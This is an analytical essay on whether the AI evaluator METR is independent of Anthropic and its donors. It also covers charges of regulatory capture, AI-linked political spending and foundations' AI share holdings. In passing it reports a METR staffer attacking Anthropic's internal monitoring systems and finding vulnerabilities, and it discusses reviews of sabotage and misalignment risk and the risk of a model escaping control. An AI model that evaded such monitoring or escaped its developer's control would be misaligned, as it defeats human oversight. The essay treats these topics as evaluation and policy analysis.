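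The New York Post focused on personal ties instead of money. According to Blaze Media's summary, the Post reported that METR came out of a research centre led by Christiano, Amodei's former housemate and OpenAI colleague, that Barnes had been close to effective altruism as a student, and that METR's chief scientist and several other staff came from Oxford. Blaze Media also cited Karnofsky's marriage. Christiano did have a link to METR, though he has since left, but a degree from Oxford is not a conflict of interest. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, also criticised METR's closeness to the labs.

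Members of the Effective Altruism Forum had raised these doubts about METR's independence from Anthropic well before 2026, citing the same marriage and Open Philanthropy's grants to ARC. One member thought METR was not really independent but saw no better candidate for the job.

Moskovitz and Berger replied about the ownership of the shares. METR's conflict-of-interest policy states that it has never taken payment for an assessment that identifies a company. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the Senate on 30 September about a different matter, incidents involving AI agents.

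### From Anthropic's shares to Coefficient

Bass was right that Moskovitz had given Anthropic shares to a foundation, but he probably overstated their value. He treated Forbes's upper limit of 0.8% as the actual holding, and he dated Forbes's $500 million estimate to early 2025, although Forbes made it in November 2025. Anthropic's value roughly tripled between March and November, so by then $500 million was a much smaller share of the company.

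By rough estimates, the shares made up between 18% and 43% of Good Ventures' assets in May 2026, so Bass was probably wrong to say they were most of the portfolio.

Bass's next step, linking Good Ventures to Coefficient, is sound because Good Ventures supplies most of the money that Coefficient directs. The link holds even though, as Berger points out, the shares never went to Coefficient.

The funding chain also includes one of the organisations Bass attacked, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. Protos found two awards to Tarbell, totalling $3.7 million, in Coefficient's online archive. Tarbell acknowledges that Coefficient had supplied most of its funding as of 2025, but says donors have no control over its reporting. Protos cited no comparable award to METR.

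### Whether METR took Coefficient's money

Nobody has produced evidence of a grant from Coefficient to METR itself. The closest link is money that Open Philanthropy recommended for ARC in 2022, when METR was still a team there. METR says a firewall kept that money away from its work.

This is believable because Tallinn was a larger donor to the team, and the team left ARC only about thirteen months into Open Philanthropy's main two-year grant.

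However, a firewall inside one small organisation provides only limited separation. If Open Philanthropy's grant paid for ARC's theoretical research, ARC could spend more of its unrestricted money on evaluations. The grant may therefore have indirectly benefited METR's predecessor by at most about $1.5 million, roughly four years before the dispute.

Money could also have reached METR through other organisations.

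| Possible route | Amount | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy grants to ARC, 2022 | About $1.5 million | Grants documented; METR says a firewall separated them from its work |
| Audacious Project, 2024 | About $17 million | Several donors pay into the project; nobody has said which of them paid for METR's part |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026 | Up to $2.2 million | All from Tallinn, although Moskovitz funded other evaluators in the same round |
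| Longview's pooled funds | Not public | METR names Longview but not the donors behind the funds |
| A RAND programme financed by Coefficient | $10 million | Alleged by SE Gyges, who concedes there is no proof of an understanding to pass money to METR |

The Audacious Project is the largest of these. METR wrote that the project "catalyzed" the funding, which suggests that it brought donors together rather than paying from its own endowment. There is no evidence that Moskovitz or Coefficient was among them, and METR could settle the matter by naming the donors.

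The most specific allegation concerns RAND. If Coefficient did pay for a $10 million grant, and the whole grant was part of the $71 million, Coefficient would be the original source of about 14% of METR's new commitments. That share is large enough for METR to mention in a report on Anthropic, but far below the "overwhelming" share that Bass's argument depends on.

### How much METR would lose if Anthropic failed

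If Gyges is right about the RAND money, Anthropic's shares became worthless, and Coefficient cut every grant by the 18% to 43% that Good Ventures would lose, METR would lose $1.8 million to $4.3 million of the $10 million. That is 2.5% to 6% of the $71 million.

METR would also lose some funding from its other donors. Tallinn might give less, and so might Schmidt, whose contribution is not public. A collapse of Anthropic might also lower the share prices of Google, Amazon and Nvidia, on which many more fortunes depend, but that would affect thousands of other charities too. On the available evidence, Bass's claim that METR "cannot afford to disrupt" Anthropic's growth is wrong.

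METR depends on Anthropic much more directly for access than through Good Ventures' portfolio. Anthropic could withdraw that access if it disliked a finding, whatever happened to the portfolio. Bass did not discuss this in the post.

### Accenture's contract

On 18 September, four days after Bass accused METR of being on Anthropic's payroll, Anthropic announced that it would pay Accenture directly to evaluate its models. Accenture's staff were to work inside Anthropic, attacking its newest models to find weaknesses, assessing whether the models behave as intended and testing safeguards. Stanciuc reported that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years.

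The announcement, as Stanciuc describes it, did not separate the cost of evaluation from the rest of that investment. If spread evenly, the investment would come to at least $200 million a year from each company. Accenture was already the largest corporate user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It is therefore Anthropic's customer, supplier and investment partner as well as its evaluator, a far closer tie than any that Bass alleged for METR.

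Anthropic said it would prefer pooled or government funding, but that neither existed yet. That is a reasonable excuse for a first contract, and Accenture is big enough to survive losing one client, although Arthur Andersen's size did not prevent its audit failures at Enron. There were also no standards for what an embedded evaluator may see or must report, so the two companies had to settle those questions between themselves.

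### What METR's team may see and publish

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access close to that of its own staff. They received company laptops, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic also encouraged its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risk.

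METR may publish its assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may ask for redactions only in narrow categories, including customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, METR can publicly describe the kind of material redacted and say whether it thinks the redaction was justified.

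These terms are much better than the ones METR had for GPT-5.6 Sol, when OpenAI's lawyers had to approve the text. Anthropic set up three tiers of outside reviewers, and METR is the only one in the top tier, with better terms than the rest. SecureBio is in the lowest tier and needs permission to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish freely.

Neither CNA nor UA.News mentions a fee. METR refuses money from labs, so its donors presumably pay the six salaries, while Anthropic provides the desks, computers and tools. These are gifts in kind, like the free tokens, but it would be hard to work inside a company without them.

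Anthropic compared the arrangement to the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thought the comparison weakened Anthropic's case. He told Global Security Mag (*Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*) that banks get larger teams with rotating staff, whereas six people would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. John Strand, who owns another security firm, called the announcement the best news he had seen all week. Krell's objection concerns how much METR can check, so changing its donors would not address it.

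Anthropic's offer is also voluntary, and METR, unlike a bank inspector, cannot compel the company to hand over a document or change a practice.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR published four reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in 2026. If Anthropic's money had made METR reluctant to criticise the company, those reviews ought to show it.

METR's mildest assessment came out in March and dealt with the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the work it was given. Anthropic showed METR an unredacted report. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly, but that more analysis would have helped in places. It covered the version METR received on 3 March, and METR reviewed the 11 February version separately. Two weeks after the March review, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three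 weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and had found several new vulnerabilities.

METR was much harsher in May. It wrote that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own employees, and METR objected to the small sample, the wording and the coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before it could do all of it.

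METR still accepted the conclusion. It said that it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone, but that its own tests, and the lack of public reports of the model automating any important field, suggested that Opus 4.6 was not capable enough. METR gave its reasons, and Anthropic's report did not reveal the miscounted answer, though a suspicious reader could say that METR rescued a claim that Anthropic had failed to prove.

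METR expected Anthropic to revise the report in response. It published its original review next to the updated one and recommended reading the original. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists private material METR had seen, including five passages missing from a public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

METR's October review examined what Anthropic's August risk report said about misalignment in high-stakes settings. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in a heading that METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low. His *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) was often critical of the company.

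So in May and October METR criticised Anthropic's reasoning but agreed with its conclusion. In November it disagreed with the conclusion too.

Anthropic had promised to have stronger security and monitoring in place by the time AI sped up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In its August report, it said it did not believe it had reached that threshold. METR examined that claim from 12 August to 29 October, using internal test scores, training data and interviews with researchers. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI.

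One of the main pieces of evidence was a set of benchmark scores that included unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that these scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup, and it saw no sign of a significant bottleneck to further acceleration.

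Cotra, who had recently led grantmaking at Open Philanthropy, wrote that by her own reading of her colleagues' report, Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" threshold had already been crossed. She credited the investigation to those colleagues. Critics could point to her career as one of the ties, but here she publicly contradicted Anthropic, in which her former employer's main donor had invested.

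The result also seems to have surprised METR. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. This is some evidence against a different suspicion, that an organisation with worried donors will produce findings that confirm their worries.

Anthropic's influence over the review lay in its power to redact. The October rules on redaction did not apply, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could publish its overall conclusions on risk and disclose whether they depended on redacted material, but Anthropic removed much of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR explained this in a summary that uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reposted in German. METR admitted that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

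Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted this, writing "We redacted a lot" in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could speed up competitors, which would make the risks worse. He also wrote that METR had complete independence, that many of its conclusions matched his own, and that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis of where it stood against its policy.

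The November review is good evidence that METR will contradict Anthropic, but weaker evidence that financial interests don't influence METR. METR published it two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, and some investors may have welcomed the news that the company was improving its products twice as fast.

Bass argues that fear of AI makes Anthropic's models look powerful and so raises the company's value. If he is right, Anthropic benefits from both reassuring and frightening reviews, so neither kind of review from METR would count against his theory. The May criticisms are harder to explain this way, because a miscounted survey answer makes Anthropic look careless without frightening anyone or helping to sell its models.

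### The Forum's letter and Bak-Coleman's critique

In November the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter on the conditions under which embedded evaluators should work. One condition was that frontier developers should rely on evaluators that are "meaningfully independent".

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman asked whether the Forum's own twelve members would qualify. His *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) traces where their staff had worked and who had funded them. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, had been a founding adviser to Transluce. Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, had advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, held a fellowship at CSET, run the AI programme at Longview and co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute. Bak-Coleman acknowledged exceptions, such as the Center for Democracy and Technology, and said his map of connections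 was not exhaustive.

His argument is simpler than Bass's and doesn't depend on anyone being on a payroll. He argues that billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities that help set up evaluators, and that staff move freely among all three. He asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell, and a charity with similar ties to them funded an organisation called "Cleaner Futures" to inspect them. He expected to hear that some donors had moved their shares into charitable vehicles and that former lab employees had sold theirs. Neither would satisfy him, because he objects to the structure itself and doubts that the public can be expected to trust it.

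Bak-Coleman's comparison with oil is a little unfair to METR. In his tobacco example, a company paid the foundation, whereas METR takes nothing from labs. A closer comparison would be an environmental group with some donors who own Shell shares, which would worry many people less. He also gives no example of a donor changing an evaluation, and he doesn't say who should do the evaluations instead.

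Bak-Coleman's main claim is that an evaluator can follow every rule about particular payments and still belong to the circle it is supposed to check. METR's answers do not address this claim. It has said that it refuses money from labs and their employees, that it has never charged for assessing a named company, and that a firewall separated it from the 2022 grant.

He makes the point with METR's own conflict-of-interest policy. The policy requires METR to record the conflicts of staff who work on a risk assessment, and then to ask whether publishing the details would leave a reasonable outsider with "materially less trust" in the result. The passage he quotes doesn't mention donors. If METR applied the same question to Tallinn, Schmidt and the people behind its pooled funds, it would have to publish how much each of them gave and what they own.

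METR can answer some of this criticism by pointing to its record, especially the reviews of May and November. That works for readers who can check the record, but in November they mostly could not, because Anthropic had removed so much of the evidence. METR therefore had to ask for the kind of trust that Bak-Coleman doubts the public will give.

He notes that the Forum's proposal borrows from the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. Those inspectors work for a government regulator that gets most of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates. People trust them, to the extent that they do, because Congress created the regulator and gave it legal powers, and METR cannot get that kind of authority by choosing better donors.

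## The accusation that Anthropic and its donors seek regulatory capture

Bass (2026) wrote that Anthropic had built a "regulatory capture machine", repeating a charge that politicians, investors and journalists had made in various forms since 2023. The most precise version is that people with a stake in Anthropic fund policy groups and evaluators, and that the rules these groups propose would favour Anthropic over its rivals. The funding is well documented, and many of the groups have proposed rules. The dispute is mostly about whether the rules would help Anthropic and whether the groups proposed them because of the money.

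Critics use the word "capture" loosely, and it covers at least three things that need different evidence.

- Capture by money: a group or an official takes a position because a donor with a financial interest is paying.
- Capture by shared belief: officials rely on experts from one circle and adopt its view of the problem, even if nobody in the circle expects to profit.
- Ordinary lobbying: a company asks for the rules it wants in its own name.

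### Fellows in Congress

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the findings for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Each of Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer's three main allies on AI legislation had a fellow working on AI or a closely related issue. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who sat on a committee that had just unveiled plans for licensing AI. Other fellows worked at the departments of defence, state and homeland security.

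The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that trains people with technical expertise and places them in government for one or two years. Open Philanthropy was Horizon's first funder, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I*. A 1970 US law lets nonprofits pay for such placements.

Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a database entry compiled from tax filings, lists about $30 million in grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures gave $11.8 million of this in 2023, when Moskovitz still owned his Anthropic shares personally. Another $14 million came from National Philanthropic Trust and Silicon Valley Community Foundation, the two donor-advised fund hosts through which most of Coefficient's money later went to MATS. The filings don't show whose accounts the $14 million came from.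 Moskovitz and Tuna supplied at least 39% of the total, and about 86% if all of the $14 million was theirs.

A licensing system could have favoured Anthropic because applying for a licence costs a small company nearly as much as a large one. The critics quoted by Politico feared instead that the fellows' interest in long-term risks would distract Congress from more immediate rules restricting technology companies. Such a distraction would have helped Google and Meta as much as Anthropic. The fellow in Blumenthal's office had come straight from OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival.

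Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said the AI industry was placing its own staff in Congress, potentially to write AI laws, and called this a conflict of interest. Horizon replied that its programme was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and that it did not screen applicants for ideology, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Horizon also says it takes no corporate or government money.

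Horizon's reply is reasonable but incomplete, because a donor can influence policy without choosing any particular law. If most of the technical advisers available to a senator come through one programme, its funders help decide which problems the senator hears about. This supports the claim of capture by shared belief, but it is fairly weak evidence of capture by money, and Congress did not pass a licensing law.

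### RAND and the executive order

RAND influenced a rule more directly. Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, set out the accusation in a 2024 letter to RAND's president, Jason Matheny. Section 4 of President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required developers of powerful general-purpose models to give the government records of their training and the results of their safety tests. Days before Biden signed the order, Matheny acknowledged that RAND had helped the White House draft it. Politico later reported that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts, particularly of that section.

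Open Philanthropy had given RAND $16 million in 2023 for work on the risks of advanced AI. When Biden signed the order, Matheny was a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and sat on a Horizon board. Cruz argued that the order would discourage innovation and protect "powerful and established AI companies".

Cruz was wrong to call Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of Anthropic and OpenAI, since its money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna. But he missed one of the closest ties. In 2024 Open Philanthropy gave RAND another $2.5 million to spend at Matheny's discretion, and he used it for a policy training programme and a research fund. Luke Muehlhauser recommended the gift, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* (2024). Muehlhauser was a director of Anthropic until sometime that year.

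A RAND spokesperson told Politico that RAND had provided initial recommendations for some of the executive order's provisions. Another statement, quoted in DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023), described RAND's job as researching important topics and sharing the results. One of RAND's senior officials had openly presented six recommendations to a Senate subcommittee in September 2023, and Cruz wrote that the order contained all six.

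The reporting rule would have done little to hinder Anthropic's smaller rivals. It initially applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, which was more than any developer was known to have used, so the first companies it covered would have been the largest labs, including Anthropic. A fixed threshold covers more companies as computing gets cheaper. If a training run of that size cost $100 million and the price halved every two years, it would cost $12.5 million after six years, which many start-ups could afford. But Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, long before prices could fall that far.

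Open Philanthropy's money probably let RAND put more staff on AI and so give the White House more help. It seems less likely that the money changed Matheny's mind. Open Philanthropy said it gave him the 2024 gift because it was impressed by his earlier work on technology and security, some of which he did at CSET, another of its grantees. The donors and Matheny had agreed about AI for years, so an official who wanted advice independent of them would have had to look elsewhere.

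### Sacks's accusation and California's bills

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then Trump's chief adviser on AI, made the accusation against Anthropic itself. In May 2025 he said on a podcast that the company habitually presented legitimate concerns in their most sensational form. He accepted that AI might escape human control or destroy many jobs, but saw no evidence to justify the level of alarm. In October he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and said its lobbying threatened start-ups, as described in Freedom Bunker's admiring account, *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026).

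The rule in dispute was SB 53, which California had adopted a few weeks earlier. It requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. In a company statement that month, Amodei replied that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. He pointed out that SB 53's main requirements did not apply to companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, an exemption he said Anthropic had supported.

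The revenue threshold addresses the charge about start-ups fairly well, but not the concern about mid-sized rivals. It exempts a company with $400 million in revenue but not one with $600 million. If complying with a law costs $5 million a year, that is 1% of revenue for a company with $500 million and 0.01% for one with $50 billion. Still, $5 million is little compared with the cost of training a frontier model, so a law that mostly requires publication is unlikely to determine which lab wins.

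Anthropic's position on an earlier California bill, SB 1047, is also hard to reconcile with Sacks's theory. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and would have required their developers to take precautions against catastrophes. In 2024 Anthropic asked the legislature to limit the state's power to enforce the bill before any harm occurred, and to drop a planned new state agency. A company that wanted a strict regulator to burden its competitors would not have asked the state to drop the agency. After amendments, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not fully endorse it. The governor vetoed the bill. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that effective altruist donors have supported, co-sponsored the bill and wanted it stronger.

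Amodei has since claimed, in a reply to a critic, that Anthropic argued for a stricter SB 53 than the one California passed, at a time when supporting regulation was politically dangerous for the company. The decisions he listed included supporting export controls and refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies, and he acknowledged that a suspicious reader could find an ulterior motive for each one. Mowshowitz reproduced the reply in October 2026 and agreed that several of the decisions had been costly, though he thought circumstances had forced some of them.

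By August 2026 Sacks was attacking a plan for an industry body, modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers, that would test AI systems before release. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences, and predicted "pure regulatory capture". He said that both Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, were behind the plan. If so, it could hardly favour Anthropic over Google, and the accusation would have to be that the leading labs were shutting out everyone else.

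Sacks made that argument on 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay on slowing down. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduced his post, which called Anthropic and OpenAI a duopoly that needed nobody's permission to slow down. He told them to stop pretending they needed evaluators to "police competitors who aren't even at the frontier". If they did not slow down voluntarily, he wrote, their proposals were another attempt at regulatory capture or an election trick.

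That is a good challenge, but a refusal to slow down alone wouldn't show whether a company's fear of AI is sincere. A company that sincerely feared AI might refuse because a less careful competitor could overtake it, and a company that wanted to hold back its rivals would also refuse. Sacks's stronger point is that an evaluator's rules cost laggards money while doing little for safety if only the leaders' models are dangerous. Applying the rules only above a high level of capability would answer most of that objection.

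### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI law that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Anthropic promoted the proposal itself rather than through a donor or policy group, so this was ordinary lobbying. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) reported that Anthropic had spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

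The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat had introduced in the House in July. The table follows the comparisons in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) and *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026).

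| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who may evaluate | Evaluators register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves | Evaluators must meet standards and obtain a licence |
| Blocking a model | Commerce must persuade a federal court, which gives its view no special weight | The government has authority to halt deployment |
| Future standards | Commerce cannot set them | Commerce can make detailed rules |
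| State laws | Overrides state laws on frontier AI and stops states suspending a model over catastrophic risk | Overrides state laws on frontier AI |

The draft allowed a lab to pay its own evaluator as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI warned that evaluators would compete to offer labs the easiest inspection at the lowest price.

All the frontier developers would have gained from the draft, because it would have made any of their models harder to stop. Bass and Sacks accused Anthropic of wanting the opposite, a powerful regime run by friendly evaluators, with METR as gatekeeper. Under Anthropic's draft, METR would have had no advantage over a consulting firm that registered the same week. The FRONTIER Act's licences would have done more to protect established evaluators.

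Critics of the draft thought Anthropic was mainly trying to protect itself from the government. It had a recent reason to do so, because in June US export controls forced it to cut off access to two of its models for more than two weeks, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*. Bullock acknowledged that even someone who took safety seriously might limit emergency powers if they did not trust the president to use them fairly. He called the draft "pretty reasonable" and praised its rules on evaluators' access to information, in comments collected in Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*.

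Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft did not contain everything the company wanted, and that its thresholds came from California law. He said Anthropic wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency but also to guard against abuse. He promised to revise the wording on state laws and to look for ways to stop labs shopping around for lenient evaluators. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz welcomed one provision that would let a court halt a lab's internal use of a model, but pointed out that the Hugging Face breach would have fallen below the draft's thresholds.

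### Critics whom Anthropic's investors had funded

Several of the draft's harshest critics worked for organisations that had taken money from Anthropic's investors. Macroscopic Ventures has funded the Institute for Law and AI, where Bullock works. Nate Soares said the bill would make it even harder for a court to block an AI that threatened humanity. He runs MIRI, which Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund has supported. Hashim wrote in Transformer, which Coefficient funds, that the draft looked like Anthropic's business interests "winning out over its purported safety concerns".

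This is the best available evidence against capture by money, because if these donors paid for support, they got very little when Anthropic most needed it. Tallinn's grant to PauseAI is further evidence against it.

Anthropic's lawyers and lobbyists drafted weaker rules than the critics demanded, so they evidently did not think stricter rules would help the company. This makes it difficult to defend Bass's theory by arguing that Anthropic benefits from strong federal control, since the company spent its lobbying effort trying to limit that control.

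The disagreement had become an open split by the time Anthropic listed its shares in November. More than 100 people protested outside its headquarters that day, including Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned in September. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, a co-founder of Guidelight, which sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, as saying that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company was still trying to show that a lab could build AI carefully and succeed commercially.

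The split makes it less plausible that Anthropic controls the movement its founders came from. It is weaker evidence about 2023, when relations were much better and Matheny, Muehlhauser and Christiano all had roles in governing the company. Evidence from that period supports capture by shared belief, because a small group with similar views supplied advisers to Congress, drafts to the White House and directors to a lab. But people the donors did not pay have always held that belief too, and by October 2026 Cruz himself was helping to draft a Senate bill on catastrophic AI risks.

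To show capture through money, critics would need evidence such as a donor requesting a particular rule, or a grantee softening its position after a donor complained. Nobody has published either. In September, Infobae also found no proof of a coordinated capture strategy or of METR acting on Anthropic's instructions.

### Political spending by rival AI interests

AI executives and investors also fund the campaign against stricter AI rules. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that began in August 2025, supports a single national law and opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave it $25 million. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, an OpenAI investor, and its two founders gave $50 million, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). OpenAI said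 the Brockmans donated in a personal capacity.

Anthropic has given at least $40 million to Public First Action, which opposes federal laws that override state rules. Amodei personally gave $1 million to the related committees. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred its nonprofit partner from spending the company's gift on elections. Anthropic was therefore paying a group to defend state AI laws while circulating a bill that would have overridden some of them.

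The spending figures below, except for the last row, come from CNBC's count of election filings up to 20 October, as reported in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. The right-hand column includes every group favouring stronger safeguards.

| | Leading the Future | Groups for stronger safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Spent on primaries | About $26 million | $32.1 million |
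| Spent on general election races | About $8 million | $6.9 million |
| Spent on Alex Bores's primary in New York | $8.3 million against him | About $15 million for him |
| Largest known AI-linked donors | Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, the Brockmans | Anthropic |

Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, lost narrowly. He was one of the critics of Anthropic's draft in October, so the $15 million did not buy his agreement either. CNBC described the committee that spent the $15 million as backed by Anthropic, which is hard to reconcile with the ban on using the company's gift for elections unless the money came from other donors or a separate gift. Public First also sent $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

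Neither side has been fully transparent. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis, the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules. HR NEWS notes in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) that Leading the Future's nonprofit arm can also run advertisements on political issues without naming its donors.

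Sacks and Bass could be right about Anthropic despite these donors' interests, but an argument based on financial interests counts against both sides. It counts more directly against Leading the Future, whose largest donors own shares in OpenAI and pay for campaigns against politicians who want to regulate it.

In 2025, during its legal fight with Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised it, including Encode and the Midas Project, and asked about their funding. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know whether Musk was behind them. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said that Musk did not fund Encode, and that OpenAI had also demanded Calvin's private messages about SB 53. A year later Calvin was one of the first to attack Anthropic's draft bill, which he said had made him "viscerally angry".

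## Foundations and donors whose wealth is AI company shares

Moskovitz, Tallinn and Macroscopic own small parts of Anthropic. Much larger blocks of AI shares belong to the OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI, to Anthropic's founders and staff, and to a charitable fund that Anthropic set up in October 2026. The owners have promised to spend most of this wealth for the public good, and some of it could pay for research on the two companies' models.

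Foundations faced this kind of conflict long before AI. A typical foundation gives away about 5% of its assets a year and invests the rest, and those investments can work against its grants.

### The Gates Foundation's oil shares

In January 2007 the Los Angeles Times published an investigation of how the Gates Foundation invested its endowment. The foundation was paying for polio and measles vaccinations in Nigeria's Niger Delta. It had also invested $423 million in Shell, Exxon Mobil, Chevron, Total and Eni, the companies responsible for most of the gas flares polluting the air there. The reporters calculated that at least $8.7 billion, or 41% of the foundation's assets apart from government bonds, was in companies whose conduct went against its charitable goals or social principles.

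The foundation first said it would review its investments, but within days it decided to keep its approach. Its chief executive, Patty Stonesifer, wrote to the newspaper that it was naive to think one shareholder could end the suffering the reporters had described, and that grants were a more direct way to help. The foundation already refused to buy tobacco shares.

Stonesifer was probably right about oil. If the foundation had sold its shares, other investors would have bought them and the flares would have kept burning. Her answer is weaker for a foundation that pays for outside checks on a company it partly owns. The shares might influence the foundation's own choices, such as which critics to fund, and selling them could change that even if it had no effect on the company.

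Foundations usually handle the problem with an exclusion list, a separate trust or mission-related investment. An exclusion list names industries whose shares the foundation won't own. Excluding an industry is easy when it makes up 2% of the endowment, and much harder when it produced the whole fortune. Even so, the Rockefeller Brothers Fund, whose money came from Standard Oil, announced in 2014 that it would sell its fossil fuel investments.

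The Gates Foundation moved its endowment into a separate trust in 2006 so that the staff who made grants did not also manage the investments. But Bill and Melinda Gates were trustees of both, and the grant budget still depended on how the investments performed.

Mission-related investment means buying shares because the foundation thinks the company will advance its aims. The Ford Foundation set aside up to $1 billion of its endowment for this in 2017. Tallinn used similar reasoning when he backed Anthropic. The conflict of interest remains and may be worse, because a foundation that bought shares in a lab on principle would have to admit a mistake if an evaluator found the lab reckless.

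### The OpenAI Foundation

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit parent became the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation received about 26% of the for-profit company, a stake then worth about $130 billion, and kept the power to appoint the company's directors. By spring 2026 the stake was 25.8%, worth about $220 billion at the company's $852 billion valuation.

OpenAI has since sought a higher price. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) gives its latest target, already reduced, as $1.25 trillion:

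0.258 × $1.25 trillion = $322.5 billion

The Foundation's actual figure would be somewhat lower, because issuing shares to new investors would reduce its percentage. The stake would still be worth about 30 times the total assets Good Ventures Foundation last reported.

At the restructuring, the Foundation promised an initial $25 billion, with no timetable, for health and for "AI resilience", its term for protecting society against the harms of AI. Manifund expects it to spend about $250 million on AI safety in 2026, which would make it the second-largest funder in the field after Coefficient. The $250 million is less than 0.1% of the stake's value at the target price. Much of the stake is hard to turn into cash while OpenAI remains private, so low spending in the first year is weak evidence of how much the Foundation will eventually give.

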